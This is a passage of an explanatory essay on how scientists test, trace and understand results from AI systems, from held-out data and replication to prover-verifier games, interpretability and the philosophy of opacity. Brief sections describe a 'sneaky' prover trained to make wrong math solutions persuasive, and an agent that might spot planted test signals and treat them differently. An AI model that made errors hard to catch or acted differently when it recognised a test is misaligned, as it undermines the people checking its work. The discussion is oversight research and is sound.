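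The team later found that the model's AUC was 0.93 on one hospital campus and 0.71 on another. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Testing on a random sample of notes from both campuses would have produced a respectable average and hidden the difference. It is therefore safer to test on a whole hospital, telescope or year that was held out of training.

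Researchers can test whether a system would detect a real signal by planting a fake one. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO project, which runs gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, secretly moved the detectors' mirrors slightly to imitate a passing wave. Everyone else knew that this might happen but not when. Software flagged the signal within minutes. The scientists spent about six months analysing it and had drafted a paper before they learned in March 2011 that it was fake. The test covered their decisions as well as the software.

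Scientists can do the same with an AI system by hiding known signals in its data. If the system finds all 30 hidden signals, it probably doesn't miss many, since a system that missed one in ten would find all 30 only 4% of the time. Scientists also need blanks, which are data with nothing to find, because a system that reports a signal everywhere would find every hidden one. Orr and Bateman's false proteins worked as blanks for AlphaFold, and the short ones exposed a weakness that tests on real proteins could not have revealed.

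The result applies only to the kinds of signal that people thought of planting. In the ATLAS search for new particles, the network rated simulated events from two of five theories as ordinary, and the physicists would have missed this if they had simulated only the other three. Research agents add another difficulty because they can read file names and notes as well as measurements. An agent might recognise a planted signal by its round numbers and treat it more carefully than the rest of the data.

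### Repeating the work

Independent replication means that another team collects new data and checks whether the result holds. The second team doesn't need to know how the AI found it.

A rough calculation shows how much experiments can raise confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose one in ten of an agent's hypotheses is true, and that true hypotheses pass an experiment 80% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true ones and 45 false ones will pass, so a hypothesis that passes has a 64% chance of being true. If those 125 are tested in a second, independent experiment, 64 true ones and about 2 false ones will pass again, which raises the chance to 97%.

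That depends on the two experiments failing for unrelated reasons. If the 45 false ones passed because a reagent was contaminated, and the second team buys the same reagent, most of them will pass again. Rerunning the same code on the same data adds even less. A second AI agent may well repeat the first one's mistake, because agents tend to choose similar methods. Testing with a different instrument or kind of experiment gives stronger support.

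A failed replication is harder to interpret. With the figures above, a true hypothesis fails a single experiment one time in five, and a real effect may also disappear because the second laboratory used a different strain of mouse. Replication is also expensive, and laboratories with a backlog of untested hypotheses can't repeat every experiment.

### Reports that people can trace

The tests so far don't examine how the system reaches its answer. Developers can also make some of the steps between the data and the written answer visible, so that a checker knows where to look.

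The simplest way to test an answer is to link each statement to the code or paper behind it. In 2024 Tal Ifargan and colleagues at the Technion in Israel described data-to-paper, a system that turns a dataset and its written description into a complete research paper. Language models propose a hypothesis, plan the analysis, write the code and draft the text in separate stages. Ordinary software passes the results between stages and tracks the source of each number. Readers can click on a number in the finished paper to see the code output it came from.

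Linking each number to the analysis that produced it prevents a language model from making up a plausible number, a common failure, but doesn't show that the analysis was right. When data-to-paper worked alone on simple research goals, about 80–90% of its papers had no major errors, and harder goals needed a person to guide it. Presumably the links also worked in the papers with major errors, and in the roughly one in five of Kosmos's checked statements that outside scientists judged inaccurate.

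Links also lead to code, which many scientists can't read. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that an agent should stop at certain points and show its choices in a form that a subject expert can judge. HACHI, for example, turns doctors' notes into plain questions, such as whether the patient has recently had surgery, and trains a simple statistical model on the answers. Clinicians discovered the problem with brain bleeds because they could see that question and its weight in the model.

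They also noticed that some questions reflected a doctor's writing habits rather than the patient's condition. One asked whether a note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, when it should have asked whether the score was abnormal. The team changed how HACHI phrased its questions. Each round of review took one or two hours, and the model improved over successive rounds, including on new data.

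A second system, Tempo, translates requests for patient records into a concise query language that clinicians can read. Language models were 2.5 times as likely to write a correct query in Tempo's language as in SQL, the usual language for databases, even though their training data did not include Tempo's language.

The evidence comes from people who helped build both systems, and they did not compare matched teams with and without the intermediate steps. Visible steps also don't show what is missing from them. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that Tempo's assistant could retrieve only some of the relevant records, and a clinician reading a tidy query might not notice.

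### Recording who decided what

Even when a paper's text can be traced all the way back to its data, readers may not learn why the scientists asked that question or chose that method. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, December 2026), Trattner points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work, so that others can check them.

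For the hypothetical mouse treatment that worked in one of three analyses, an entry might read: "The agent suggested three analyses on 4 March. We chose the second after seeing all the results." This would tell a reviewer more than "We used AI for data analysis". The timing matters because a positive result is much stronger evidence if the team chose the analysis before seeing any results.

Such records are rare. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers usually named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had rejected. The network has published an open protocol called TRACE for recording these decisions. Draft principles from the International Science Council (2026) also ask researchers to disclose how AI may have influenced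 their results. They ask for less disclosure when AI gives minor help than when it replaces a researcher's own decisions.

*Back to Basics* (2026), an article on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, objects that publishers already ask for too much, that vague and demanding rules have made researchers less open about using AI, and that more detailed reporting does little for reproducibility. The objection is strongest against long forms that people fill in from memory when they submit a paper. A few dated lines written during the work take less effort, and software could produce some of them automatically. But researchers can leave out an embarrassing decision, and an agent that writes the record may not give its real reasons. The most useful parts are those that somebody can check against the files, such as what the agent ran and when.

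### Training AI to write answers that are easy to check

Developers can also train the model to write answers that a less capable reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school-level mathematics problems.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a language model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with those from a less heavily trained model.

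The alternative is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then they train the prover by rewarding it for solutions that convince the verifier. These must be correct when the prover plays a helpful role and incorrect when it plays a sneaky one. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training in the next round, so it stops being fooled by the same trick.

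The sneaky role matters because rewarding approval alone can teach a model to make wrong answers persuasive. In one problem from OpenAI's account, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age, which is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, an error that is easier to miss.

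Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although only the small model, not people, had served as the verifier. People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

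Making answers readable reduced accuracy, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. The helpful prover improved only about half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Kim and Lee divide the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a weaker model can check it. The translator loses reward if it changes the solver's answer or makes a wrong answer look convincing. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the 2024 method reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that the older method's low score may be partly because the model had no chance to work out the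 answer before writing its proof. They used small, old models and did not test the translations on people.

A translated solution may not describe how the solver found the answer. This omission does little harm in mathematics, but it is more serious when the answer is a pattern in data.

Newer models aren't necessarily easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much smaller models the opening parts of reasoning written by 12 open models, and measured how often they reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked second to last in how much it helped. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model can still write reasoning that weaker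 models can use. The study didn't test human readers.

Prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which solutions to reward. Such problems are common in school, but the answer to a new scientific question isn't known yet. A model might learn to write checkable arguments on solved problems and continue to do so on unsolved ones. Kirchner and colleagues tested only school mathematics, so this is still untested for interpreting experiments.

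### What a machine-checked proof certifies

A proof checker such as Lean tests each step of a proof mechanically, so the persuasiveness of the argument has no effect on the result. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the code, provided the checker has no bug. A mathematician can rely on this without following any of the steps. Lean can also list every axiom a proof depends on, which exposes any extra assumptions someone has added.

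When a proof checker accepts a proof, that doesn't show that the formal statement is the one people intended, or that the mathematics describes the world. Engineers might prove that a reactor stays below 300 °C according to a set of equations, but only measurements can show whether the real reactor follows those equations. A valid proof may also give a human reader no idea why the theorem is true.

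## Can people learn what the machine has found?

To understand a result that a machine has proved or predicted, scientists have to get something out of it that a person can learn, such as a formula, a named feature, a skill or a simpler argument.

### From a network to a formula

Ordinary regression starts with the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and finds the constants that fit the data best. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways to search. Some programs combine terms from a fixed list, so they fail if the right term isn't on it. Others build formulas out of symbols and improve them by mutation and selection. A third group first looks for properties, such as symmetry, that let the program split the problem into easier ones.

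In a well-known demonstration, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues took NASA's positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, and trained a neural network on the first 30 years. For each pair of bodies, the network calculated a force from the distance and direction between them. It then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by a number specific to that body to get its acceleration. The researchers did not supply the masses or the law of gravity. Training adjusted the network's weights and the 31 numbers until the calculated accelerations matched the real ones.

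The network's accelerations were off by only about 0.2%, but nobody could read a law from its weights. The researchers therefore recorded the forces that it calculated for 500 new examples and ran a symbolic regression program called PySR on them. PySR rewards a formula for improving on the next simpler one, and charges it for extra length:

score = ln(previous error / new error) / (new length − previous length)

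Suppose a formula with 9 symbols has an error of 0.5, one with 13 symbols has an error of 0.005, and one with 17 has an error of 0.0049. The 13-symbol formula scores ln(100)/4 = 1.15. The 17-symbol formula scores only 0.005, because its four extra symbols hardly improve the fit. PySR tested over 100 million formulas on the planetary forces, and the one it selected was equivalent to F = G × M₁ × M₂ / r², Newton's law of gravitation.

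The formula was also more accurate than the network it came from. Orbits calculated with the network drifted off course after several months, while those calculated with the formula stayed much closer to the real ones. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. An astronomer can also apply the formula to a galaxy, whereas the network works only on distances and masses like those in its training data.

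Lemos and colleagues had built several physical assumptions into the network. They made it treat the forces between two bodies as equal and opposite and divide force by something that acts like mass, and they trained it on randomly rotated copies of the solar system so that it wouldn't favor any direction. They say the method would not have worked without such assumptions, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without making some. But they knew which assumptions would help because they already knew the law they were looking for.

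The method has also produced at least one new formula. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues applied it to a simulation of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the mass in the universe. They obtained a formula that predicts how concentrated the dark matter is from the masses of nearby structures. The formula was more accurate on unfamiliar data than the network was. Cosmologists can use and test it, but they still have to work out why it holds.

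### Good predictions without the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built no such physics into their network. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planet positions to predict each next position. The predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even in solar systems not in the training data.

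The researchers then trained the model a little further on some examples of the true gravitational force and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. They ran symbolic regression on its predicted forces for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. When they did the same with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

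Part of the failure may come from the test itself. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion, so a heavy planet and a light one with the same starting position and velocity follow the same orbit. The force depends on the planet's mass, yet the orbit contains almost no information about it. Lemos and colleagues had the same difficulty with bodies that barely pull on their neighbours. But the lack of information about mass can't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

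A model can predict an orbit without using the concept of force. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. Given enough earlier positions to determine the ellipse and the planet's speed around it, a program only has to continue the curve.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues tested whether transformers do this. The earlier set-up had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so the model had learned only a rough map of space, probably too rough to calculate distances. They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates, then varied how many past positions the model received.

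With 100 positions, the model's internal signals encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force came out at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The reason lies in the equation for a small time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

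The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The only missing quantity is the acceleration from the Sun's pull, so a model given two positions has to learn to calculate it. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them instead, and this gave better predictions because using many points averages out the noise. If the researchers had picked the model with the lowest error, they would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

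Those ellipses describe the planets' motion correctly, but someone planning a flight to Mars can't use them to work out what happens when a rocket fires its engine. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) argues more generally that in large datasets with many indirect measurements, incompatible mechanisms can produce nearly the same relationships within the range of the data. Accurate predictions and a coherent story are then not enough to show that anyone has found the right mechanism. To tell the candidates apart, researchers have to find a case where the mechanisms would produce different results, usually by changing the system or going outside that range.

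### Looking inside models of biology

Liu and colleagues found the force inside their model because they knew to look for it. A biologist examining a model of proteins may want to find features that aren't on anybody's list. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder. The ATLAS autoencoder forced each collision through a narrow layer, but a sparse autoencoder does the opposite and spreads a model's internal signals over a much wider layer, with a penalty for using many units at once:

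loss = (size of x − x̂)² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

Here x is the list of signals inside the model, x̂ is the rebuilt list, each f is the strength of one feature, and λ sets the penalty. Only a few features are active for any one protein, so a biologist can collect the proteins that activate a feature most strongly and see what they have in common.

Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford University did this with ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, in a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with up to 46 individual neurons. One feature responded to a known motif in a protein whose database entry didn't mention it, and Simon and Zou confirmed the motif was there using a second database.

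Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, has features that mark the boundaries within genes and another that responds to viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The viral DNA feature also responds to the pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between their CRISPR repeats, which suggests that it tracks the DNA's origin and not just its location.

A case from January 2026 came closer to new knowledge. The company Goodfire examined a Prima Mente model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire reported that the model relied heavily on the length of the fragments, which researchers had not been using as a sign of Alzheimer's. A simple classifier based on fragment length also worked on a separate group of patients.

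None of these three projects tested the meaning of a newly found feature in a laboratory experiment. The protein and DNA features matched what was already in biologists' databases. The Alzheimer's result passed a harder test on new patients, but this doesn't explain why the disease would change the length of the fragments. The lengths can also depend on how long a blood sample waits before processing, so a clinic would want to rule out a difference in handling.

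Features that match nothing in any database may be the most valuable, but they are also the hardest to use. Each could be an unknown biological signal or a quirk of the training data, and the autoencoder's output doesn't show which. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature and watch the model's output change, which shows what the feature does in the model but not whether cells work that way. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* mentions a similar project on recordings of brain activity, and calls it ironic that researchers now need "scientific models of our scientific models".

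### Lessons for grandmasters

People can also learn from examples without first putting the idea into words. In a study released in 2023 and published in *PNAS* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal signals for the lines of play it preferred with those for weaker lines, and looked for patterns that consistently separated the two. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. It also had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that showed it. For each remaining pattern, they picked positions where it showed up especially strongly.

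Four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. They then studied other positions along with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried a new set.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 positions for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four players together would have improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, with the fourth player getting just one more position right.

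All four players improved, but no comparison group spent the same time on ordinary difficult positions, so some of the gain could come from practice. The positions in the last set may also have been easier. The study counted AlphaZero's preferred move as correct, and the players may have noticed that this tended to be the move that looked wrong. There was no later test of whether they kept the skill or used it in their games.

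Nobody gave the grandmasters a description of the concepts in words, so they could have learned to recognise one without being able to explain it. That matters less for a chess player than for a chemist, who may develop a feel for which reactions work but still has to persuade other chemists. Chemists also wait much longer than chess players to find out whether a guess was right.

Go players have been learning from machines for longer. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who co-created the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, recalls that AlphaGo Zero arrived at the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It later dropped some of them for its own variations, which professionals now study and play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play rose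 after programs overtook the best humans. This study had no control group either, and some players may have memorised good moves without learning why they are good.

### Reworking designs and proofs

Experts can also take an AI's result apart and rebuild it in terms they know. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari did this with gravitational-wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). In the LIGO detectors, a laser beam splits in two, travels down two four-kilometre arms and recombines, so a tiny change in an arm's length alters the light that comes out. The researchers' program started from a large grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters and adjusted all their properties together to make a simulated detector as sensitive as possible.

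Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that the first designs were too complicated for people to understand. The team removed the parts that made no difference, then spent months working out why the rest performed so well. One design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. This reduced quantum noise, apparently through a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10–15% more sensitive if its builders had known about it.

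The link to an existing theory gave the team a reason, beyond the simulation, to expect the ring to work in a real detector, though nobody has built one yet. The team published 50 designs, and physicists have not yet explained all of them.

Krenn had a similar experience in quantum optics. Dharna and colleagues describe computer-designed experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Krenn and colleagues extracted a general way of entangling particles of light from one of these designs and published it in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity". They could then use the idea in experiments the program hadn't designed.

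Computer scientists did the same kind of work on proofs in 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that a method could. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), which lowers the exponent to 1.9992.

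For a list of a billion numbers, the method saves less than 2% of the steps, even before counting overhead, so nobody will use it for its speed. It matters for theory because researchers had relied on the old assumption to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster either. They now need to know which of those arguments fail and whether the new technique applies to other problems. A shorter proof makes the key step easier to find and reuse.

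In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. All these researchers are specialists, and they are few compared with the hundreds of AI-written papers still unread. They can also choose results that look easy to simplify, so their successes don't show that most AI proofs have a short version.

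### Building with familiar parts

Scientists could avoid much of this translation by having the AI build its model from parts they already understand. Jakob Macke's group at the University of Tübingen works this way. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl divide this research into constraining, building and interpreting models.

Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) describe the building step in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*. A language model writes simulators, which are programs that produce artificial data from a stated mechanism. For a nerve cell, the mechanism might be channels that open and let charged particles through. The method keeps a population of simulators and improves it in rounds. It weights each simulator by how well it accounts for the real data, and when a few have most of the weight, it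 drops weak ones and copies strong ones. The language model then rewrites some of the copies, using the code of their predecessors and written comments on how those predecessors performed.

A simulator's weight is the probability it gives the real data, averaged over all plausible settings of its adjustable numbers. This averaging lowers the weight of simulators that could fit anything. Suppose one simulator can produce only four outcomes and another can produce 50, with each simulator's outcomes equally likely. If the experiment gives an outcome that both can produce, the first gets a weight of 1/4 and the second 1/50, even though the second would fit perfectly with the right settings.

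Wahl and colleagues report accurate models with interpretable mechanisms for data from neuroscience and pharmacology. They also prove that an ideal version of the method would settle on the right probabilities for the competing models, given a large enough population. The proof assumes that the language model can propose every model worth considering and that the weights are exact, but the working version only estimates the weights. The simulators can be hundreds of lines long, so a scientist may understand every part and still struggle to see how the parts together produce the result.

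Readable code can also describe the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish larva whose wiring was known exactly. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units while the fish watched moving stripes. The best program easily beat standard forecasting methods on the kinds of stripes used in training, but it did badly on a new combination of movements, and its connections between the units were wrong.

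The researchers then supplied a wiring diagram that showed which units were connected, but not the strengths or signs of the connections (whether one unit excited or inhibited the other). With that constraint, the search closely recovered the signs and strengths, and the resulting model also worked on the new stripes.

In another test, Lueckmann and colleagues removed the visual input from the true circuit and had it predict from past activity alone. It did worse than a simple guess that activity would stay the same. The circuit's activity dies away when the fish sees nothing, but the fish was watching stripes throughout the real recordings. A search using only past activity would therefore have rejected the correct mechanism.

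For real animals, they recommend giving the model the sensory input and the wiring diagram, and testing it on conditions left out of training. With a real fish, however, there is no known correct mechanism to check the result against, and researchers have complete wiring diagrams for only a few small animals. Building from known parts also limits what a search can discover. If a cell uses a mechanism that nobody has thought of, the language model may combine known parts into something that imitates it.

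### When there may be no short explanation

All these methods may fail for some systems because any adequate description would be too long for a person to grasp. Bence Ölveczky, a neuroscientist at Harvard University, raises this possibility in *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, 2026). Early in his career he could trace signals step by step through the retina and through the circuits that zebra finches use to sing. The cortex was much harder, and he thinks explaining complex behaviours may require a new concept of "understanding".

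Mathematicians measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. By this measure, most possible data have no short description. Fewer than one in 500 strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by ten or more digits, because there are too few shorter programs. Measurements of nature are far more regular than random strings, so we can't conclude anything about the brain from this. There is also no general way to prove that a large dataset has no shorter description than the best one found so far.

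A short law can also take a lot of work to apply. The equations for air flow fit on a page, but a forecaster still needs a supercomputer to predict next week's weather. Similarly, a neuroscientist might find simple rules for how connections between brain cells change and still have no quick way to explain what a particular brain has learned.

Human height is a case where the evidence points to a long explanation. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues analysed data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent genetic variants associated with height. In people of European ancestry, these accounted for about 40% of the variation in height. A handful of genes would account for much less. Heights in a population roughly follow a bell curve because thousands of small effects add up. That explanation is short, but there is probably no short explanation for why one person is 3 centimetres taller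 than another.

With the planets, the fit improved sharply when PySR reached Newton's law and hardly at all after that. Researchers can look for the same pattern elsewhere by measuring how accuracy changes as they allow longer formulas. If accuracy keeps rising slowly as the formula grows to thousands of terms, there is probably no short formula in the variables they are using. They should also check that the search can find a short law planted in simulated data with as much noise as the real data.

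Whether a search finds a simple law depends heavily on the choice of variables. Ptolemy's astronomy placed the Earth at the centre and, as The Transmitter recounts, predicted the planets well for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. An astronomer who only tried more circles could have concluded that planetary motion has no simple description. Failure to find a simple law is more convincing evidence that none exists when several groups have tried quite different variables, using methods that can find laws planted in test data. Even then, a single short formula that works would overturn the conclusion.

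## Does a correct result need to be understood?

Scientists sometimes have a result that has passed every test but nobody can explain. Some philosophers and physicists think passing the tests is enough. Others think the work is incomplete without an explanation. The two groups can misunderstand each other, because "understanding" may mean understanding the AI model or understanding the part of nature it describes.

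### Relying on what people have tested

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for trusting its result. Nobody could know all of these steps in a large computer simulation, because there are too many to check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept this and ask how anyone can still have good grounds for believing the output.

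Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck, but if a reliable machine made it, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, even if the person drinking it doesn't know how the machine works.

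Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement between models with different structures, such as an epidemic model that follows individual Italians and one that follows whole populations
- the record of success and failure of the methods used
- the knowledge of experts, which they consider weak evidence on its own

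Each source has to be reliable too. A simulation of chance events will mislead people if its random-number generator isn't random, so somebody has to test the generator, and the testing method needs testing as well. Durán and Formanek say they can't tell where this chain of tests ends. But scientists trust ordinary laboratory instruments, which have the same problem.

Sutherland, a working physicist, holds a version of this view, preferring reproducibility to interpretability. Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at the University of Basel, told Malone that people could check even a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, made a similar argument at a meeting of laureates that Mihai (2026) describes in *AI Is Changing Science*. Jumper wants to know what was in the training data and whether the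 tests resemble the way scientists will use the model. He also wants tests on data that didn't exist when the model was trained, because people will use it on later problems. He pointed out that crystallographers may find conditions that make a protein crystallise without fully understanding why those conditions work.

A high test score isn't enough, though, even for a reliabilist. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, it did no better than guessing, which suggests it had not simply memorised the photos. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

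Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal from the network's output, however accurate it is. The label "criminal" depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang did not connect their network to any of the research on these. Durán therefore asks for evidence, besides technical performance, that the system fits with established science and that other researchers have debated and replicated its results. This account is more convincing than one based on accuracy alone, but it is also closer to the opposing view, because it still requires somebody to understand crime, even if nobody has to understand the network.

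### When AI only makes the suggestion

Philosophers have long distinguished between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that an opaque model does no harm if scientists use it only to arrive at ideas.

One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Each knot has geometric properties and algebraic ones, including a number called the signature, and mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were related. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so there was probably something to find. The team then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians formed a conjecture, constructed knots that violated it, and revised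 it into a theorem:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of knot K, the slope is a number calculated from the three inputs, vol and inj describe the size and narrowness of the space around the knot, and c is a constant. So twice the signature can't be very far from the slope. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be just as valid if the network's success had been a fluke.

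Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. The best theory predicted their locations with an AUC of 0.583, barely better than chance, while a deep network reached 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three they had not previously thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a simple model with two free parameters could predict the locations about as well as the network. This fits Duede's argument, since the network's main contribution was to show that much better predictions were possible, but it also means that a deep network wasn't necessary to make them.

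The argument works only where scientists can justify the result some other way. Duede concedes that people who treat a network's output as a finding in its own right generally need to know how the network works, and gives protein structure prediction as an example. Durán would say that good evidence of reliability is enough.

AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million predicted structures, most of which nobody will ever measure. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that such predictions count as scientific knowledge, and that scientific knowledge can therefore be strongly opaque. In *The Silicon Illusion*, Burns (2025) disagrees, arguing that "knowledge without understanding is no knowledge at all" and that biologists could not verify even a fraction of the structures.

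Biologists can estimate AlphaFold's error rate by checking a sample of its predictions instead of all of them. But the proteins with measured structures aren't a random sample, because they are the ones somebody managed to purify and thought worth the effort. AlphaFold may do worse on the rest. Explaining how the network works might help biologists guess which proteins it gets wrong, but they would still have to measure some of the neglected ones to find out.

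### The link between model and world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks people worry too much about the opacity of models. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of segregation that anyone can run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. Running the model in a computer program whose code nobody has read makes no difference to what it explains. Sullivan points out in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the model at first lacked evidence that real people's preferences affect where they live. Until that evidence arrived years later, the model showed only how segregation could happen.

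Sullivan calls this kind of gap "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to explain. She compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Evidence for the link | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma from photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance can be a sign of cancer | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
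| Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records | Partial, because it may be picking up doctors' decisions to order tests | That records can predict disease, and which patterns to investigate |
| Guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak, because it relies partly on grooming and on how people pose | Almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

The third network was accurate, with an AUC of 0.91 for men when it had five photographs of each person. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but those hormones don't explain how someone poses for a dating site.

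Opacity can't be the whole explanation, since the networks are equally opaque and people learn very different amounts from them. It may still be a problem, because researchers need some idea of what a network responds to in order to establish the link. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them has learned nothing about wolves, and Sullivan herself recommends image-highlighting methods to catch such cases. Other philosophers have objected that her argument works for a modest kind of understanding but not for explaining why something happens. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with Schelling's model and treats these networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause.

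Sullivan has since qualified her position. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that the more harm a mistake would do, the more transparency and outside evidence a model needs.

### Understanding as an aim of science

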